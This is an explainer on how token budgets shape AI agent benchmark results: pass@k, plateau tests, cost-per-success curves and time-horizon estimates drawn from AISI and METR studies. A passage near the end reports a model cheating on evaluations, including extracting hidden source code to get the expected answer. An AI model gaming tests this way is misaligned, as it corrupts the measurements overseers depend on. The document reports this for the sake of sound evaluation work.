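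The team measured even the gains without feedback by crediting a run if any of its answers was right, although neither the agent nor a user would know which one to keep. Scoring each run by its first or last answer lowered success rates on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where agents often reached a good answer and then made it worse. On SWE-Bench Pro, they tended to keep a correct answer once they had found it. A small pilot suggested that having a language model choose among the answers could recover much of the loss on some benchmarks. An evaluator should state which answer counts.

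### When to stop a run

An agent allowed 999 submissions may spend millions of tokens resubmitting the same answer. McFadyen and colleagues therefore added a repetition guard. When an agent made three or more submissions in a row without using another tool, a separate model compared them and ended the run if they all meant the same thing. On FrontierMath, the guard compared all submissions in the run, even if the agent had done calculations between them.

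In the runs without feedback, the guard ended 65.5% of attempts on TerminalBench and between 92% and 100% on each of the other four benchmarks, so the token cap ended few attempts on those four. A plateau on those benchmarks means that agents had settled on an answer under this guard, and a different prompt or harness might have kept them searching. The guard may also be stricter on some subjects than on others, because the judging model may recognise equivalent answers better in some fields. To check for this, an evaluator can let a sample of runs continue after the guard would have stopped them and count how many later succeed.

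Another option is to ask the agent whether it can still finish. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded complete runs by five leading models, then replayed each run and, at every turn, asked the same model how much more budget it would need or whether the task had become impossible. All five models underestimated the budget they still needed more often than they overestimated it. On runs that eventually failed, they still rated success as feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget.

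Stopping a run as soon as the model declared the task impossible saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs. It also lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. That may be a good trade for a company running thousands of routine jobs, but an evaluator testing what a model can do may be looking for exactly those lost successes.

Evaluators can save money more safely by reducing the number of runs. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces optstop, a tool that stops repeating a task once the estimated success rate is precise enough or has settled. It requires more data when the estimated rate is below 1%, since one rare success can be the most important result of a safety test. In trials on public benchmarks, it saved 57% to 97% of planned runs without affecting the scores. It can save less when a test has only five runs per task. Evaluators can first use the tool in a "shadow mode",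 which runs the full test and reports where the tool would have stopped.

### One long run or ten short ones

An evaluator with 10 million tokens for a task can give them all to one run or divide them among ten runs of 1 million each. A long run lets the agent build on earlier work and correct mistakes. Ten short runs help if the agent tends to commit early to a bad approach, because each run starts fresh.

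The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each short run has an independent probability p of solving a task, then

pass@10 = 1 − (1 − p)^10

Suppose one run with the whole budget would succeed 60% of the time. If runs with a tenth of the budget succeed 10% of the time, at least one of ten will succeed 65% of the time, so splitting the budget is slightly better. If the short runs succeed only 5% of the time, the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 40%, and the single long run is better. Splitting helps only if a tenth of the budget is enough to make real progress.

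McFadyen and colleagues compared the two approaches at the same total budget. The scores below are averages over the six models at each benchmark's full cap. The last column gives the total budget at which ten short runs begin to beat one long run.

| Benchmark | pass@1, one long run | pass@10, ten short runs | Gain in points | Splitting pays from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 2.8 | 9–10 million tokens |
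| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 2.8 | 23–30 million |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 6.3 | 5–10 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | 18.9 | about 219,000 |
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | 28.3 | about 23,000 |

The large gains came on the two benchmarks where agents answer questions without tools. Attempts on these can be short, about 2,300 tokens on HealthBench when splitting the budget starts to help. On the other three, an agent has to explore files or test ideas before answering, and each new run repeats that work. The FrontierMath gain is also too small to support much of a conclusion, because each of the 12 tasks is worth more than eight points.

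Newer models gained less from splitting the budget into many short runs on all five benchmarks. The trend was clearest on TerminalBench and weakest on SWE-Bench Pro, though it rests on only six models. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did better with one long run than with ten short ones, and Opus 4.6 also did so on TerminalBench. A test that splits its budget this way may therefore understate what the newest models can do more than it does for older ones.

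Pass@10 also assumes that someone can recognise the right answer. In the example with a 10% success rate per short run, a user who picks one of the ten answers at random is right 10% of the time, not 65%. Software tests can often identify the working solution, but many expert questions have no quick check. METR's July note on capability metrics cites a 2024 study by Brown and colleagues, who found that without an automatic checker, choosing answers by majority vote or with a scoring model stops improving results after several hundred samples.

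Grading mistakes can also inflate pass@10, because ten attempts give the grader ten chances to accept a wrong answer. McFadyen and colleagues checked the model that graded Humanity's Last Exam against two stronger models and found that it had accepted one of 2,186 wrong answers. That error rate could add at most about half a percentage point to pass@10.

The 28.3-point gain on HealthBench is less certain, because part of it may be grading noise. The grader scored 17% of the checked answers at least 0.2 too high on a scale that mostly runs from 0 to 1, and a similar share too low. The team argues that such errors cancel out on average. But pass@10 counts a success if even one of the ten answers scores above the threshold, and each additional answer increases the chance that a grading error lifts one over it.

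### Shortening a long run on paper

To measure success at a tenth of the cap, McFadyen and colleagues reused their long runs instead of running agents with the smaller budget. They counted a success if the agent had submitted a right answer within the first tenth of the token cap. This saves a great deal of money, because one set of long runs yields results for every smaller budget.

The method works if the agent would have acted the same way with the smaller budget. METR points out that this holds only when each step depends on what has already happened and not on what the agent expects. An agent that knows it has 10 million tokens may spend the first million reading the code and submit nothing in that time. Scored at 1 million tokens, its run is a failure, but an agent that knew it had only 1 million might have tried a quick repair and succeeded.

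The estimated budgets at which splitting starts to help could therefore be too high, if agents use a small budget better when they know about it. They could also be too low, since an agent that knows its budget is small may give up or rush. METR considers the size of the effect unclear. The placebo experiment of Nabi and colleagues suggests that it is small for models that make little use of budget information, and the work of Lamb and colleagues suggests that it will grow if developers train models to use that information.

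An evaluator can run agents on some tasks with an enforced small token cap that the agents know about, then compare their success rates with those of longer runs cut off at the same number of tokens. If the rates differ by more than chance would explain, the low-budget results should come from separate runs with the small cap.

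## Running a budget sweep and reading the curve

Long runs scored at every smaller budget produce a full capability curve. To draw one, evaluators run every task several times at a single high cap and record how many tokens each run had used when it first succeeded. The run then counts as solved at that budget and every larger one. McFadyen and colleagues express the procedure in two formulas:

S_i(t) = s_i if κ_i ≤ t, and 0 otherwise

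S(t) = (S_1(t) + S_2(t) + … + S_N(t)) / N

Here N is the number of runs, s_i is the final score of run i, and κ_i is the number of tokens the run had used when it first reached that score. On a pass-or-fail task, s_i is 1 if any submission was correct and 0 otherwise, so S(t) is the share of runs that succeeded within t tokens.

Suppose five runs each have a cap of 10 million tokens. Four of them first succeed after 2, 3, 4 and 8 million tokens, and the fifth never does.

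| Budget (million tokens) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs solved | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| S(t) | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 60% | 80% | 80% |

The failed run stays in the total at every budget. Leaving it out would raise the final score to 100%. *DecompGym* (2026), which tests whether agents can design algorithms that split up hard problems, also keeps every task in the total. It plots success against both working time and tokens. The choice between them matters because average time and average tokens had a correlation of only 0.47 across eleven models.

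When tasks give partial credit, a run that scores 0.50 after 5,000 tokens and 0.52 after 50,000 counts as zero under these formulas until it reaches 50,000. This makes the curve too low at small budgets. Plotting the best score each run has reached by each budget avoids the problem.

Logs do not always contain the running token count that the method needs. In *OpenRUA* (2026), where coding agents control robots, OpenAI's Codex logged a running total of output tokens after every model response, but Claude Code reported only a total for the whole run. The researchers had to estimate how many of those tokens each turn used, partly by counting four characters of visible text as one token. An evaluator should check that the harness logs a running count before starting the sweep.

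### Testing for a plateau

Evaluators usually plot the budget on a logarithmic scale, so that each doubling takes up the same width. To judge whether a curve has flattened by the cap, McFadyen and colleagues calculate its slope over the last doubling:

g = (S(cap) − S(cap/2)) / log₁₀(2)

Dividing the gain from one doubling of the budget by log₁₀(2), about 0.301, converts it to a gain per tenfold increase. If a score rises from 60% at 5 million tokens to 62% at 10 million, g is 2/0.301, or 6.6 points per tenfold increase. The team counts growth as weak when g is below 1, or less than 0.3 points from the last doubling. Here g is well above 1, so 62% is a lower bound on what the agent could score with more tokens.

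The threshold is strict enough that a few runs can decide the result. On SWE-Bench Pro, each model made 500 runs with feedback and 500 without. One success in the second half of the budget adds 0.2 points to a 500-run curve and gives a g of 0.7. Two successes give a g of 1.3. This may be why the benchmark showed no clear pattern, with Opus 4.5 passing the threshold only without feedback and Opus 4.6 only with it. On FrontierMath, where each curve is based on 60 runs, one late success gives a g of 5.5.

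A result below the threshold can be just as fragile. If none of 60 independent runs succeeds late, the true rate of late success could still be as high as about 5%, which would make g about 17. Repeated runs of the same 12 tasks are not independent, so the real uncertainty is larger. The number of late successes should therefore appear next to g.

The late burst of submissions that METR watches for can also inflate g. If the burst follows a flat stretch, agents may have been holding back answers, in which case the flat stretch was not a real plateau.

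When a curve is still rising at the cap, there is no plateau score to report. METR's July note on capability metrics suggests that the return on extra spending can serve as the measure instead. If the curve is roughly straight with the budget on a logarithmic scale, this return is the number of points gained per tenfold increase in budget. It describes only the range tested, and projecting it further requires additional assumptions.

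### Gains beyond the usual budgets

McFadyen and colleagues compared scores at their caps with scores at the budgets that evaluators usually publish. The table gives the average gain across six models and the spread around it. Where published budgets cover a range, the gain is relative to the score at the top of the range. The last column is each gain divided by the number of tenfold increases between the two budgets.

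| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Cap (tokens) | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 932,000 to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 473,000 to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

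The gain on TerminalBench was small, but the cap was only 1.4 times the largest usual budget, and over that range the curve rose more steeply than the one for Humanity's Last Exam. On HealthBench, a budget more than 600 times larger made almost no difference.

The gains behind the two large averages varied widely between models. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Opus 4 and GPT-5, plateaued early, while the later ones mostly kept improving. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 ± 12.3 points with correctness feedback and 8.3 ± 7.5 without it. The exam's gain is probably also a little too high, because its published limit of 64,000 counts only output tokens, but the study treated it as a limit on total tokens. The comparison therefore starts from a smaller budget than evaluators allow.

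These results seem to conflict with AISI's *More compute, more capability*, which reports that raising budgets from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro by about 25%. The main difference is that AISI measured from 1 million tokens, while the gains in the table start from 7.3 million and 16 million. A curve that passes through 50% at 1 million tokens, 73.7% at 7.3 million and 75% at 10 million would gain 25 points between 1 million and 10 million tokens, but only 1.3 between 7.3 million and 10 million. AISI also does not say whether its 25% is in percentage points or relative to the starting score. A rise from 60% to 75%, for instance, is 15 points but a relative gain of 25%.

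Both comparisons are useful because published limits vary so much. One million tokens is near the bottom of the range for TerminalBench, so AISI's figure is the better guide to how much a test with a low limit misses. The smaller figures apply to tests that already use the highest published limits.

### Late successes in cybersecurity tests

In AISI's March 2026 study with Irregular, models solved 8% of AISI's cybersecurity tasks only after using between 10 million and 50 million tokens. Each organisation tested models released in or before November 2025 on some of its private tasks. AISI capped runs at 50 million tokens and Irregular at 1,000 turns, and both used some form of compaction. If AISI had capped runs at 10 million tokens, it would have recorded that 8% as beyond the models' ability.

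AISI found that success rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. As an illustration, it describes a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. The budget doubles about 4.6 times over that range, so each doubling adds about 5.4 points. The first doubling would require an extra 2 million tokens per run, and the last would require an extra 25 million for the same gain.

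Irregular's runs cost from under $1 on easier tasks to nearly $100 on a few hard ones. Repeating runs is the larger expense. At AISI's average of about $10 per run, five runs on each of 71 tasks cost about $3,550 for one model. The two organisations had enough runs to show that larger budgets helped. However, AISI says they had too few to estimate the success rates precisely, and that the curves and plateaus could shift with more data.

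McFadyen and colleagues later found that all ten models they examined on AISI's set of 71 cybersecurity tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. AISI has since reported that the latest models score higher with more than 100 million tokens, so the upper end of this curve is still unknown.

### The cost-per-success curve

The evaluator can also use the data from a budget sweep to calculate the cost per success at each possible cap. This is what all the runs would have cost in total with that cap, divided by the number that would have succeeded within it. The next table shows the results for the five invented runs at $1 per million tokens, assuming that a run stops as soon as it succeeds.

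| Cap (million tokens) | Runs solved | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | $10 | $10.00 |
| 3 | 2 | $14 | $7.00 |
| 4 | 3 | $17 | $5.67 |
| 5 | 3 | $19 | $6.33 |
| 7 | 3 | $23 | $7.67 |
| 8 | 4 | $25 | $6.25 |
| 10 | 4 | $27 | $6.75 |

The number of tokens used per success is lowest at a budget of 4 million, then rises as the two unfinished runs keep using tokens. The success at 8 million causes a second dip, which is common when there are few runs.

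AISI and Irregular both found this fall and rise in real data on difficult tasks. AISI attributes the rise to runs in which the agent has already made a fatal mistake, followed a useless approach or met a problem it cannot solve. A cap chosen at the lowest point will look slightly better than it is, because the evaluator used the same runs to choose it and to measure it. A fresh set of runs gives a fairer estimate.

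Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead*, published in December 2025, shows how much failed runs can add to the cost per success. On one cybersecurity challenge, a model succeeded in 4.16% of runs at an average cost of $40.18 per run, or $965 per success. The successful runs cost only $7.15 on average, while the failed runs continued to the 1,000-turn limit. If every success had come by $7.15, stopping all runs at that point would have cut the cost per success to about $172 or less. But a rate of 4.16% is one success in 24 runs, so these figures may be based on very few successes.

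If no run succeeds, cost per success is undefined. Irregular recommends reporting how much was spent on the attempts, because a task that remains unsolved after $10,000 is very different from one abandoned after $2. The evaluator can also calculate a rough lower limit on cost per success. After sixty failed runs at $5 each, the true success rate could still be as high as about 5%, so each success might cost as little as $100.

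### Why a curve goes flat

A flat curve shows that one model gained little from longer runs on a particular set of tasks, with one harness and one set of rules. It does not show that the model has reached its limit. The height of the plateau is the first clue to why the curve flattened. In AISI's 32-step exercise on a simulated company network, the oldest model, Sonnet 4.5, and the newest, Mythos Preview, both plateaued within 100 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues think Sonnet 4.5 had reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps.

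The choice of tasks can produce a plateau too. AISI suggests that curves rise smoothly because each larger budget lets the agent solve another group of tasks. If a benchmark has no tasks that need between 5 million and 50 million tokens, its curve will be flat over that range even for a very capable model.

A harness can also end the search too soon, through a turn limit, a repetition guard or poor compaction. Even without such limits, one long attempt may be a poor use of the tokens. joelbkr's *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, a blog post by METR staff, gives an example from RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning research problems. A single attempt typically levelled off, but the best result kept improving as the number of attempts grew. A harness that started new attempts one after another and kept the best solution would therefore turn a flat curve into a rising one.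 This works on RE-Bench because agents can see their scores as they go.

Some agents stop early. On PostTrainBench, where agents have ten hours on one GPU to train a language model further, Sonnet 4.5 and several GPT-5 Codex models stopped after two to four hours on average. Longer runs tended to score higher, but this does not prove that the agents would have done better if they had continued.

Missing feedback is another cause. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) tested four ways for Claude Sonnet 4 to use the same token budgets on 15 hard programming tasks.

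| Use of the budget | Passed with 1,000 tokens | Passed with 5,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One long stretch of reasoning | 60.0% | 73.3% |
| Best of several independent answers | 80.0% | 77.8% |
| One agent revising after feedback | 57.8% | 93.3% |
| One agent proposing and another reviewing | 62.2% | 91.1% |

With 20,000 tokens, the methods that used feedback passed at least 97.8% of the tasks, while the other two levelled off well below 100%. An evaluator who tried only independent answers would have seen a plateau near 80% and might have mistaken it for the model's limit. The test was small, so each task was worth almost seven percentage points. Dividing the budget differently also raised the reasoning-only score to 86.7%. Even so, the gap between 77.8% and 93.3% at the same budget amounts to more than two tasks.

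Agents can't test a HealthBench answer by running it, which may partly explain the benchmark's flat curve. Resubmission did raise scores, but almost all of the gain came from the first few short answers, probably within the first 16,000 tokens, so it does not contradict the flat curve.

Sometimes the model lacks a fact that no amount of reasoning can supply. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) tested 14 reasoning models on factual questions without letting them look anything up. When o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens, its accuracy barely changed. Gemini 2.5 models improved by over six points on one benchmark as their reasoning budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, because the smallest budgets had often cut off their reasoning. Doubling the budget to 2,048 tokens brought no further gain.

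The team explains the ceiling with an argument from information theory. Some facts, such as an obscure person's birthday, do not follow from any general pattern, so a model can only get them from its training or from the question. Further reasoning only processes that information, so it may help the model recall a stored fact but cannot supply a missing one. The argument does not apply to an agent with a search tool, which can bring in new information.

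Longer reasoning also changed how often the models answered. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the share of questions that GPT-5 mini answered wrongly rose by more than 15 percentage points as its reasoning grew from about 300 to 3,300 tokens. For gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, 95% of the new wrong answers were to questions it had declined to answer at the lower reasoning setting. A curve of correct answers alone would look flat in such a case, even though the model had become less reliable. A sweep on factual questions should therefore also plot wrong answers.

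McFadyen and colleagues could not tell whether the plateau on HealthBench came from missing knowledge, the grader or the harness. An evaluator can separate these causes by changing one thing at a time on a sample of tasks. If a search tool raises the curve, the model probably lacked knowledge. If a stronger grader finds improvements that the first one missed, the scoring was at fault. A gain from a different harness suggests that the first one was limiting the model.

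### When more computation hurts

The cumulative curve can never fall, because a run that has succeeded once counts as solved at every larger budget. It therefore doesn't show when an agent finds a good answer and then replaces it with a worse one. To detect this, an evaluator can score the answer the agent had at each budget, or do separate runs with different amounts of reasoning.

Gema, Hägele and colleagues took the second approach in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025). They wrote simple counting questions, such as how many fruits someone with an apple and an orange has, and added irrelevant statements about probability. The answer was always two. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as it reasoned longer. When the distraction was a piece of code, accuracy fell to about 80%. The model's reasoning sometimes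 included the simple answer but then returned to the irrelevant details.

The team varied reasoning length in two tests. The first asked for a particular amount of reasoning, and the second sampled five answers to each question and ranked them by length. When questions contained five distractions, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% as reasoning got longer in the second test, but the first test showed no such pattern. Long reasoning in R1 may therefore be partly a symptom of confusion. Opus 4, however, got worse with longer reasoning in both tests.

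Gema and colleagues designed these tasks to expose failures, and found no similar decline on standard arithmetic benchmarks. In a grade-prediction task, longer reasoning led models to rely on plausible but irrelevant information, but a few worked examples largely fixed the problem. The results show that extra reasoning can do harm, but not how often it does so in ordinary work.

Agents show a related pattern on real software problems. Bai and colleagues had eight models attempt each of 500 tasks four times and ranked the four runs by cost. Accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next, then stopped improving. In the more expensive runs, agents repeatedly viewed and edited the same files.

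This does not mean that a lower cap would have improved the results. The researchers did not set how many tokens each run used, and a run often uses more because it is already going badly. A cumulative curve can keep rising even if the longest runs fail most often, since a few of them still succeed. Testing whether the extra tokens themselves do harm requires running the same task with different budgets.

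## Estimating a time horizon at a stated budget

A token cap affects long tasks more than short ones. An agent may finish a ten-minute task with most of its budget left, then run out halfway through a ten-hour one. A time horizon depends on the task length at which success falls off, so changing the cap can change the horizon a great deal.

Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues found in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* that successful runs on the same task use broadly similar numbers of tokens, measured on a logarithmic scale. A cap below that range therefore makes nearly every run on the task fail, while a cap above it stops almost none of the runs that would have succeeded. For example, AISI estimates that its 32-step network exercise would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget under 30 million tokens, so a test capped at 10 million would have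 recorded no completions.

### Refitting the horizon at each cap

An evaluator can estimate the time horizon at any budget B below the cap from the same long runs used for the capability curve. The evaluator scores each run as it stood after B tokens, so a run that succeeded only later counts as a failure. Fitting the logistic curve to these scores gives the horizon at B, and repeating the fit for other budgets shows how the horizon grows with budget.

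A success that takes more than B tokens should count as a failure when estimating what the agent can do within B tokens. The same scoring would be wrong for estimating what the agent can do with no limit, because a run stopped at the cap might have succeeded with more tokens. The name of the result should therefore include the budget, as in "80% horizon at 2.5 million tokens".

AISI's fit includes a penalty that discourages extreme curves. Without one, a model that solves almost every task could receive an almost arbitrary horizon. In March 2026, METR corrected an error in its own penalty that had affected its published estimates.

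This method can lower the cap after the fact but cannot raise it. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of security agents, set a low cap on DeepSeek v4 Pro's runs on Cybench, a public set of cybersecurity tasks. The model seemed to gain almost nothing from larger budgets, but the runs could not show how it would have performed above that cap.

The logistic curve can also give odd results when a cap removes successes only on long tasks. Suppose an agent makes the same number of runs at each of three task lengths.

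| | High cap | Low cap |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 1-hour tasks | 80% | 80% |
| Success on 4-hour tasks | 50% | 30% |
| Success on 16-hour tasks | 20% | 0% |
| Fitted 50% horizon | 4 hours | 2 hours 15 minutes |
| Fitted 80% horizon | 1 hour | 1 hour 5 minutes |

The low cap nearly halves the 50% horizon but slightly raises the 80% horizon, even though no run has improved. The cap removes successes on long tasks, which makes the curve steeper and raises it for short tasks. Evaluators should publish success rates by task length next to each horizon so that readers can see when this happens.

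### The cyber results at 2.5 and 50 million tokens

*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes AISI's regular series of time horizons on short cyber tasks. AISI allows 2.5 million tokens per task and uses an 80% reliability threshold. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes under these rules. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest.

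In mid-2026, AISI estimated horizons on these tasks at larger budgets. Raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the 80% horizon for the best models of the time from about 2 hours to about 14 hours. One recent model's horizon rose from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours.

The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, because the longest task in the suite takes 12 hours and only six tasks take eight hours or more. A 2-hour horizon for Claude Mythos Preview is hard to reconcile with AISI's earlier report that the model solved all six of those long tasks on every attempt within 2.5 million tokens. The 2-hour figure may instead come from a trend line through several models, but AISI does not say so. The increase between the two caps is better supported than either horizon.

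Errors in the human times also affect the increase less than they affect the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would move METR's software horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Similarly, when two caps are compared on the same set of tasks, doubling every human time would double both horizons and leave their ratio unchanged.

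The token cap also affects how fast progress appears, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. For models released over the previous year, AISI found that the frontier trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. Here is an invented example with two models released a year apart.

| | Older model | Newer model | Doublings in a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
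| 2.5 million tokens | 15 minutes | 2 hours | 3.0 | 4.0 months |
| 50 million tokens | 30 minutes | 14 hours | 4.8 | 2.5 months |

The larger cap doubles the older model's horizon but multiplies the newer one's by seven. With the larger cap, the horizon therefore doubles 1.6 times as often over the same year, making the trend 60% steeper.

Dividing AISI's best-known doubling time, 4.7 months at 2.5 million tokens, by this factor of 1.6 would be a mistake, because the two numbers describe different periods. AISI made the 4.7-month estimate in February 2026 from models released since late 2024, before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came out and far exceeded the trend. The factor comes from models released over roughly the year to spring 2026. The period matters because the pace has changed. AISI's estimate was 8 months in November 2025, whereas leaving any single model out of the February estimate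 moves it only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. A doubling time for 50 million tokens has to come from a fit at that cap, with the same models and dates as the fit it is compared with.

AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's software results since late 2024. The two figures are close, but they come from different tasks and token limits, so the agreement may be partly a coincidence.

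### How tokens needed grow with human time

An evaluator who knew how many tokens a task of a given length requires could choose a cap before running the test. AISI looked for such a relation in 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own cyber tasks. For each task, it took the fewest tokens that any agent had used to solve it, from 20 models on the software tasks and 11 on the cyber tasks. The results followed a power law:

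tokens = c × (human time)^b

Here c is a constant, and the fitted exponent b was roughly 0.7 to 1.0. A task that takes a human ten times as long needs ten times as many tokens if b is 1, and five times as many if b is 0.7.

AISI also offers a rule of thumb, in which a one-minute task costs thousands of tokens, an hour-long task costs millions and a week's work costs billions. This rule implies a much steeper relation. An hour is 60 times as long as a minute, and millions are about 1,000 times thousands, so

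b = log(1,000) / log(60) = 1.7

The vagueness of "thousands" and "millions" can't explain the gap. Even if a one-minute task took 10,000 tokens and an hour-long task took 1 million, the exponent would be 1.12, still above the fitted exponents. If a one-minute task takes 5,000 tokens, the fitted exponents predict between 88,000 and 300,000 for an hour-long task, well short of millions.

AISI described this analysis as forthcoming work. The paper by Jorgensen and colleagues is apparently one of the technical papers AISI promised. Its abstract deals with token use on individual tasks but gives no exponent for human time, so the discrepancy is unresolved.

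One possible explanation is that the rule of thumb describes ordinary runs, while the fit describes the successes that used the fewest tokens. In an ordinary run, the agent rereads its history at each turn, so the token count grows faster than the number of turns. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) found this pattern in all 27 models tested on 191 tool-use tasks. For the exponent to be 1 or less, either the number of turns would have to grow more slowly than human time, or compaction would have to keep the history short.

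The fitted exponent could also be too low. A task appears in the data only if some agent solved it, so long tasks that need more tokens than the cap are missing. Random errors in the human times flatten the fitted line further. At least one bias works in the opposite direction. Agents solve easy tasks more often, so they have more chances to succeed with unusually few tokens, which lowers the minimum token count for short tasks and makes the line steeper.

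Individual results vary too much to support a single rate of tokens per hour. The next table compares two of AISI's results with one from MirrorCode, a benchmark by Epoch AI and METR in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch. AISI reports that a recent model used up to 1 billion tokens on MirrorCode work that would take a human engineer weeks. The table uses an assumed value of 100 working hours for "weeks".

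| Task | Human time | Tokens | Tokens per human hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest of AISI's short cyber tasks | 12 hours | At most 2.5 million | At most 210,000 |
| AISI's network exercise | About 20 hours | At least 30 million | At least 1.5 million |
| MirrorCode | 100 hours (assumed) | Up to 1 billion | Up to 10 million |

The network exercise takes a person less than twice as long as the 12-hour task but needed at least 12 times as many tokens. No plausible exponent would explain that increase, so the kind of task must matter as well as its length. The MirrorCode figure can't be compared directly with the other two because it is the most tokens a model used rather than the fewest it needed.

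Over a narrow range of lengths, human time is a poor guide to token use. Bai and colleagues compared human difficulty ratings with the tokens that agents used on 500 software problems, only three of them rated above four hours. The Kendall rank correlation was 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement. About 7% of the problems rated under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average problem rated over an hour. This result is compatible with AISI's because Bai and colleagues included failed runs, while AISI used only the cheapest success on each task. Evaluators can use human time to estimate a token cap to within perhaps a factor of ten, and then need a pilot test to check whether runs are reaching it.

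### Why twenty times the budget gave seven times the horizon

With twenty times the budget, the frontier horizon in AISI's cyber tests rose sevenfold from 2 hours. It would have risen twentyfold, to 40 hours, with an exponent of 1, and 72-fold with an exponent of 0.7.

An exponent of about 1.5 would produce exactly this increase, so it may look like evidence for the steeper rule of thumb. But that reading assumes that tokens were the only thing holding the agents back. The chance of success on a task of length t within budget B is a product of two parts:

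p(t, B) = s(t) × a(t, B)

Here *s* is the success rate with no cap, and *a* is the share of those successes that come within *B* tokens. Raising the budget can increase *a* to at most 1 but does not change *s*. Suppose that an agent with unlimited tokens would succeed on 84% of 14-hour tasks, and that 95% of those successes come within 50 million tokens. Its success rate at that cap is about 80%, and a larger budget could add at most about four percentage points.

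The success rate without a cap falls on longer tasks because they contain more steps that the model may lack the skill for and more chances to make a mistake it cannot undo. Agents can also perform worse in very long runs. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes an earlier comparison in which coding agents worked in sessions of up to 100 million tokens. They improved faster than a series of independent attempts at first, but fell behind as the sessions grew.

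The share of successes that fit within the budget may also be lower than AISI's power law suggests. The power law uses the successful run by any agent that took the fewest tokens, which could be one lucky run by the most efficient model. An 80% horizon needs a larger budget because a single model must succeed in most of its runs, including those that take more tokens.

Finally, a suite whose longest task takes 12 hours can't reliably measure a 40-hour horizon. This limit may have lowered the frontier estimate, but it doesn't explain why the model that started at 40 minutes reached only 4 hours, when an exponent of 1 would have put it at about 13 hours. A 4-hour horizon is well within the range of the suite's task lengths.

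### METR's check on Opus 4.5

By contrast, quadrupling Opus 4.5's cap to 32 million tokens barely changed its horizon on METR's software tasks. If AISI's sevenfold gain were spread evenly across doublings of the budget, a fourfold increase would have multiplied the horizon by about 2.5. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Opus 4.5's original horizon as about five hours, so at that rate it would have risen to about 12 hours.

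The model's age does not explain the difference, because Opus 4.5 benefited from a larger budget on AISI's cyber tasks and hardly at all on the other set. McFadyen and colleagues included it among the ten models that were still improving on the cyber tasks at 50 million tokens.

A likely reason is that agents in AISI's cyber tests learned whether each answer was correct and could continue if it was wrong, while a run in METR's tests normally ends when the agent submits. In one run that METR examined, Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan and realised only at the last step that its solution was poor. It submitted it anyway instead of trying another approach, and a larger budget would not have changed that.

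METR also started at 8 million tokens and AISI at 2.5 million, so some of AISI's gain may have come between those two budgets. METR's check shows that 8 million tokens were enough for one model on one suite in the Claude Code harness, but not that they would be enough for a newer model or longer tasks.

METR's token cap varies by model, and in the same study it allowed GPT-5 16 million tokens. METR does not list the caps on its page of current estimates, so a reader cannot tell what budget each published horizon is based on.

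### When the tasks are too easy

METR's most recent horizon estimates are too uncertain to show a moderate effect of the budget. Cotra, who works at METR, reports a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Doubling the horizon to about 24 hours would still leave it within that interval.

The estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depends even more on how evaluators count the runs. In its June evaluation, METR (2026) found that the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested in the same basic harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways.

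| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, whereas AISI found a sevenfold gain from raising the budget. A larger budget also gives an agent more time to find a way to cheat, so an evaluator comparing caps should check the additional successes at the higher cap especially carefully. In the title of METR's November update, Kinniment and colleagues describe capabilities relevant to AI research as "getting harder to measure".

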